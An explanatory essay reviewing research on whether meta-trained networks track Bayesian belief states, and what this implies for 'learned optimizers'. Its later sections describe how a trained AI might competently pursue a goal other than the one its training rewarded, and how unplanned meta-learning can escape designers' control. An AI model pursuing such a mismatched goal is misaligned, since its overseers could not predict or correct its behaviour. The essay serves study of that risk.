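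On most tasks, the ordinary and predictive networks both earned close to the optimal reward, but the ordinary one matched the belief states less well. For example, Kuo and colleagues translated Bayesian states into the bottleneck on the dynamic Tiger task with 80% accurate hints. The output errors were nearly identical, at 0.0201 for the ordinary network and 0.0199 for the predictive one, but the state errors were 0.063 and 0.018. They drew the test data from the Bayes-optimal agent's play, which they consider a more stringent test than using the network's own play.

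Kuo and colleagues found the mismatch in the Bayes-to-network direction mainly in the states, whereas Mikulik and colleagues found it in the outputs. The methods may explain the difference. Kuo and colleagues describe no reduction to principal components, so their translation has to reproduce a layer's entire state, with no part filled in by averages. Surplus states that lead to the same choice would produce this pattern, because the translation could not predict which of them the network was in, but the error would hardly affect the output. If this reading is right, the later study supports the surplus-state explanation better than the 2020 scores do.

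The ordinary meta-learner also failed to act optimally on two tasks, the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accurate hints and the oracle bandit. The oracle bandit has eleven levers and lasts six pulls. One of the first ten levers gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh, the oracle, gives a tenth of the winning lever's number, so a reward of 0.3 means lever 3 is the winner. The best strategy is to pull the oracle once and then the winner five times. The ordinary network learned to pull the oracle but did not use the result consistently. Its bottleneck had a state error of 0.51 in the Bayes-to-network direction, compared with 0.02 for the predictive version, which learned the optimal strategy.

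The improvement is limited to part of the network. On the ordinary two-lever bandit, the predictive version's recurrent layer matched the Bayesian states worse than the ordinary network's did (an error of 0.21, compared with 0.11), even though its bottleneck matched them much better. So whether a network "represents" the belief state can depend on which layer one examines.

Kuo and colleagues also varied the training method. Training the recurrent layer on reward as well as prediction brought no consistent improvement. Removing a penalty that limits how much the bottleneck's contents change from one step to the next made the match worse on most tasks. Prediction seems to supply the useful information, while the penalty discourages the network from storing more than it needs.

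The study also tested how well the networks transfer to new tasks. Networks trained on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accurate hints were given 80% accurate hints without further training. The predictive version averaged a return of −15.94, close to optimal, and the ordinary one averaged −25.56. The predictive version also learned faster when the winning lever in the oracle bandit moved from the first five levers to the next five. However, the ordinary networks had not mastered either original task, so their weaker transfer may partly reflect weaker play on those tasks. Comparing networks that earned the same reward in training would isolate the effect of their internal states.

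### Belief states in transformers

Recent studies have also found belief states in transformers, the networks behind current language models, even though transformers compute each prediction from the whole preceding text instead of passing a single state from step to step. Most of these studies use data from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between hidden states and emits symbols. The best forecast of such data depends on the probabilities of the hidden states. In small transformers trained on it, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that the final layer reproduced the geometry of the Bayesian beliefs but an intermediate stage had a very different structure. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models sequences of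 20,000 symbols from 40 such processes, without further training. Linear maps recovered the beliefs from the models' activations with a best fit (R²) between 0.83 and 0.99 across models and processes, where 1 is perfect. Implanting a different belief shifted the models' forecasts towards those it implied, while implanting a random one did not. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, but a belief also determines the probabilities of the next symbol, and Balcells and colleagues could not rule out that this component of the belief caused the shift. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the behaviour of two interacting agents and found a separate belief about each. Replacing the belief about one agent moved the forecast about 98% of the way to the Bayesian answer for the new belief, although the intervention did not work for every process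 they tried.

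## What the findings say about learned optimizers

Mikulik also co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper about trained networks that are themselves optimizers. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that also fits the definition, that network is a "mesa-optimizer", or learned optimizer.

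The danger they describe is that the network's objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to head for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same in training either way. The difference would appear only in a maze where the doors were blue and something else was red.

Something can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Whether the 2020 networks were learned optimizers depends on whether they learn while their weights are fixed, search among options, and have an objective of their own.

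### Learning without search

In the 2020 study, the networks' forecasts and choices improved during each episode even though their weights stayed fixed. Mikulik and colleagues describe such a network as "an online learning algorithm".

That algorithm can be very simple. The ideal coin predictor only updates its counts and applies a formula. Its forecasts minimise the log-loss, but it never computes the log-loss or compares candidate forecasts. The benchmark bandit player only looks up precomputed Gittins indices and pulls the lever with the higher one. Future payouts were weighed when the indices were computed, before the game began, so the only search left during play is, arguably, the comparison of two numbers.

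Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimization. Selection generates and compares options, as a search algorithm does, while control steers towards an outcome as events unfold, as a thermostat does. Demski wants "optimization" to cover both, and notes that Hubinger and colleagues restrict it to selection. A network that updates a summary and reacts to it could therefore be an optimizer in Demski's sense but not in theirs.

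### A dispute over an earlier result

Shortly before the study appeared, users of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argued over an earlier result from DeepMind. In 2018, Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues used rewards to train recurrent networks on series of related tasks. The networks kept improving at new tasks after their weights were fixed. When the odds of a payout alternated between stable and volatile periods, the networks also changed how quickly they responded to new results, much as people do. Wang and colleagues described this as one learning algorithm giving rise to another.

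The post that started the discussion described the result as a fairly clear case of a learned optimizer and tentative evidence that training tends to produce them. Its author found this alarming because the researchers had not set out to build a second learning algorithm.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from basic theory. A player who does not know which lever is best has to try the levers and use the results, so any good policy for the task adapts to its observations. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, and it did so here. Shah compared this with a network that plays the video game Pong and has to observe the ball before moving the paddle. He accepted calling the adaptation learning, but thought it provided almost no evidence that the network's weights encoded a search.

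Evan Hubinger agreed that the result was not new and gave no information about the network's internal structure. The post's author found this hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper, in which Hubinger and colleagues had described this type of meta-learning research as the closest existing machine learning came to producing learned optimizers. The two positions are compatible because meta-learning may be a likely place to find inner search even if no one has yet found it there experimentally.

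The author also cited an experiment that tested whether such a network was planning ahead with an internal model of its task, and found that its choices looked like planning. This is a better argument than adaptation alone, but choices cannot prove that the network was planning, because a fixed rule applied to a sufficiently rich summary of the past can produce the same choices.

Another participant thought the network might be following a crude rule, such as choosing whichever option had done best over the last ten steps 90% of the time and at random otherwise. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that such a rule is suboptimal. Citing Ortega and colleagues, Branwen said these networks instead learn the sufficient statistics of the Bayes-optimal solution.

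Demski at first took the result as significant evidence that learned optimizers are common, but later considered it only weak evidence. He also argued that there is no sharp line between predicting well and learning. A weather model may learn that rain tends to follow rain. If the patterns of rain keep changing, the model has to infer the current pattern from recent days, and it starts to resemble a general learning algorithm, though it may still contain only a very good set of conditional probabilities.

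### What the internal comparison adds

The 2020 study supports Branwen's reply. The networks' memory states translated well into the Bayes-optimal agent's statistics, which could not have happened if the networks had remembered only the best recent option. Mikulik and colleagues also looked inside the networks, which partly answers Hubinger's objection.

However, the study's method cannot detect search. Simulation compares the states that two machines pass through and the outputs they produce, but not how they calculate each output. For example, two bandit players could both store the wins and losses for each lever, but one could look up its next move in a table while the other works through every possible continuation of the game before each pull and picks the best move. If the table is correct, each player simulates the other perfectly, although only one searches. Even a perfect match in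 both directions would therefore not have shown whether the meta-trained agents search. Mikulik and colleagues say that they compare agents at the "computational level", the neuroscientist David Marr's term for what a system computes, as distinct from the procedure it uses.

The networks are unlikely to run an elaborate search, because they make each choice in a single pass through a few layers. In forum comments from September 2020, Mikulik considered whether a network might predict the reward for each action and then pick the best. He guessed that existing meta-learners "don't do anything so sophisticated", and Hubinger thought this was probably right.

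Mikulik also suggested a simpler reason why learning moves into a network's memory. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, which is a poor way to track evidence within an episode. A recurrent network can keep a summary of that evidence in its activations and update it in whatever way suits the task. He proposed avoiding the word "learning" in the discussion, or using it only for changes to the weights, because a policy can respond to observations in sophisticated ways without running a reinforcement-learning algorithm internally.

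Researchers have found more direct evidence of search in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can get them permanently stuck. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from rewards without a built-in planning procedure. They trained linear readouts to recover, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. The readouts showed routes forming inside the network before it made the moves. By altering these routes, the researchers could steer the network's behaviour.

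Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Some of its connections extend routes forwards and backwards across the board. The strength of its activations works rather like a score and helps determine which of several competing routes survives. Because the network contains both candidate plans and something like a measure of their value, it comes much closer to the 2019 definition than anything Mikulik and colleagues found. The difference in tasks may explain why, since a good summary and a fixed rule are enough for a two-lever bandit, while a single careless push can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable.

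### Whether the networks have goals

The 2020 study provides little evidence about objectives. Its bandit networks were trained and tested on the same kinds of payout, so a network with a different objective that favoured the same choices would have behaved the same way. The researchers also did not look for an objective represented inside the networks.

Mikulik came to regard goals as more important than search. In comments collected on the page *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he says he would happily drop the claim that trained agents are well described as optimizers. He wants to keep the claim that an agent's own goals, however one describes them, are in general distinct from the reward used in training. He also points out that an agent that pursues the wrong goal is not automatically a learned optimizer. More than a year after publishing an introductory post on the subject,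 he wrote that "learned goal-directedness" would probably have been a better name for what the 2019 paper described.

Shah similarly distinguished three worries in reply to Mikulik. The broadest is that a trained agent fails harmfully in new situations. A narrower one is that it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one, and the narrowest is that it contains an explicit search, a model of the world and a utility function. Shah thought that the 2019 paper led most readers to focus on the narrowest worry, and wanted them to focus on competent pursuit of the wrong goal instead. Mikulik largely agreed, and said that by "mesa-optimizer" he usually meant an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal.

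On this view, a network that does not search could still be unsafe, so researchers would also want to know how it behaves when conditions differ from those in training.

### A fair coin after biased training

One of the 2020 tasks used coins drawn from a Beta(1, 5) prior. On average, these coins land heads one time in six, and only about one in 32 lands heads at least half the time. Suppose an agent trained on them meets a fair coin and sees 10 heads in 20 tosses. The update rule adds the observed heads to the prior's 1 and the observed tails to its 5, so the Bayes-optimal forecast for another head is

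(1 + 10) / (1 + 5 + 20) = 11/26 ≈ 0.42

The true chance is 0.5, and an agent trained with a uniform prior would have forecast exactly that. The Beta(1, 5) agent's inference is still correct, because among the coins it trained on, those that gave 10 heads in 20 tosses landed heads on the next toss about 42% of the time.

The theory therefore predicts the direction and size of the error, and that the error will shrink with more tosses. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the forecast would be 0.48. A trained network should follow these numbers closely, because about one training episode in 53 contains exactly 10 heads. The forecast after 20 tosses comes one step later than any the network made in training, but the networks in the study continued to perform well in longer episodes.

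The prediction is less secure if the tosses alternate between heads and tails. The ideal agent ignores their order and still gives 0.42 after 20 tosses. The trained network might not, because its memory may preserve the order. This sequence also appears in only about one training episode in ten million, so the network's errors on it have almost no effect on training. If the input were something other than heads or tails, the Bayesian model would not define a correct answer.

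Someone who knows the prior can predict how an ideal agent will misjudge an unfamiliar coin. Experiments are needed to tell whether a trained network will make the same misjudgement, and the question becomes harder to answer the further the data are from the training data.

### Meta-learning that nobody planned

The calculation also requires knowing the prior, which the researchers chose themselves in the 2020 study. Ortega and colleagues argue that a network can also become a meta-learner when it trains on a single continuous stream of data, without separate tasks or a designer who resets its memory. They call this spontaneous meta-learning.

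The argument relies on limited memory. A network with finitely many memory states must return to at least one of them repeatedly in a long enough stream. With fixed weights, it cannot distinguish these occasions and must respond the same way each time, even though different data may follow. The response with the lowest average loss accounts for all the continuations, weighted by how often each occurs. Each return to the state therefore works like the start of a new episode, with the possible continuations as the tasks and their frequencies as the prior.

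For example, someone might occasionally swap the coin during an endless series of tosses without saying so. A network that predicts the tosses would benefit from learning to identify each new coin from its first few results, and in doing so it would adapt to tasks that nobody had defined.

Ortega and colleagues warn that designers cannot easily control what a network learns in this way, and that the network might develop undesirable properties. In the coin example, nobody would know that the network's prior was Beta(1, 5), so nobody could calculate its error in advance. This worry is narrower than the one about learned optimizers, because the unplanned algorithm might do no more than count. The 2020 study did not test the idea, since it used separate episodes. A network whose memory consists of real numbers may never return to exactly the same state, in which case the argument holds only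 approximately.

### Can findings carry over from one agent to another?

Mikulik and colleagues hoped that their method could eventually group equivalent agents together, so that researchers could study one agent in a group and safely apply what they learned to the rest. The comparison doesn't require either agent to be Bayes-optimal, so researchers could in principle use it on systems for which no ideal solution is known.

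Translating the Bayes-optimal agent's states into the network's often produced the wrong outputs, so the 2020 results do not show an exact match. If the two simulated each other exactly on every possible input, anything true of one's responses would also be true of the other's. Approximate matches also do not divide agents into separate classes. If forecasts within 0.03 of each other count as equivalent, then 0.50 matches 0.52 and 0.52 matches 0.54, but 0.50 does not match 0.54. The bandit measure could also put two agents in the same class even though they often choose different levers.

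Mikulik and colleagues think the main obstacle to using the method on more complex agents is finding test data that cover enough of an agent's possible experiences. Even with coins, tests can miss rare failures. A network could match the ideal agent except for giving an absurd forecast after 19 heads in a row. Under the Beta(1, 5) prior, such a run occurs about once in 42,500 episodes, so a test of 500 episodes has about a 1% chance of including one.
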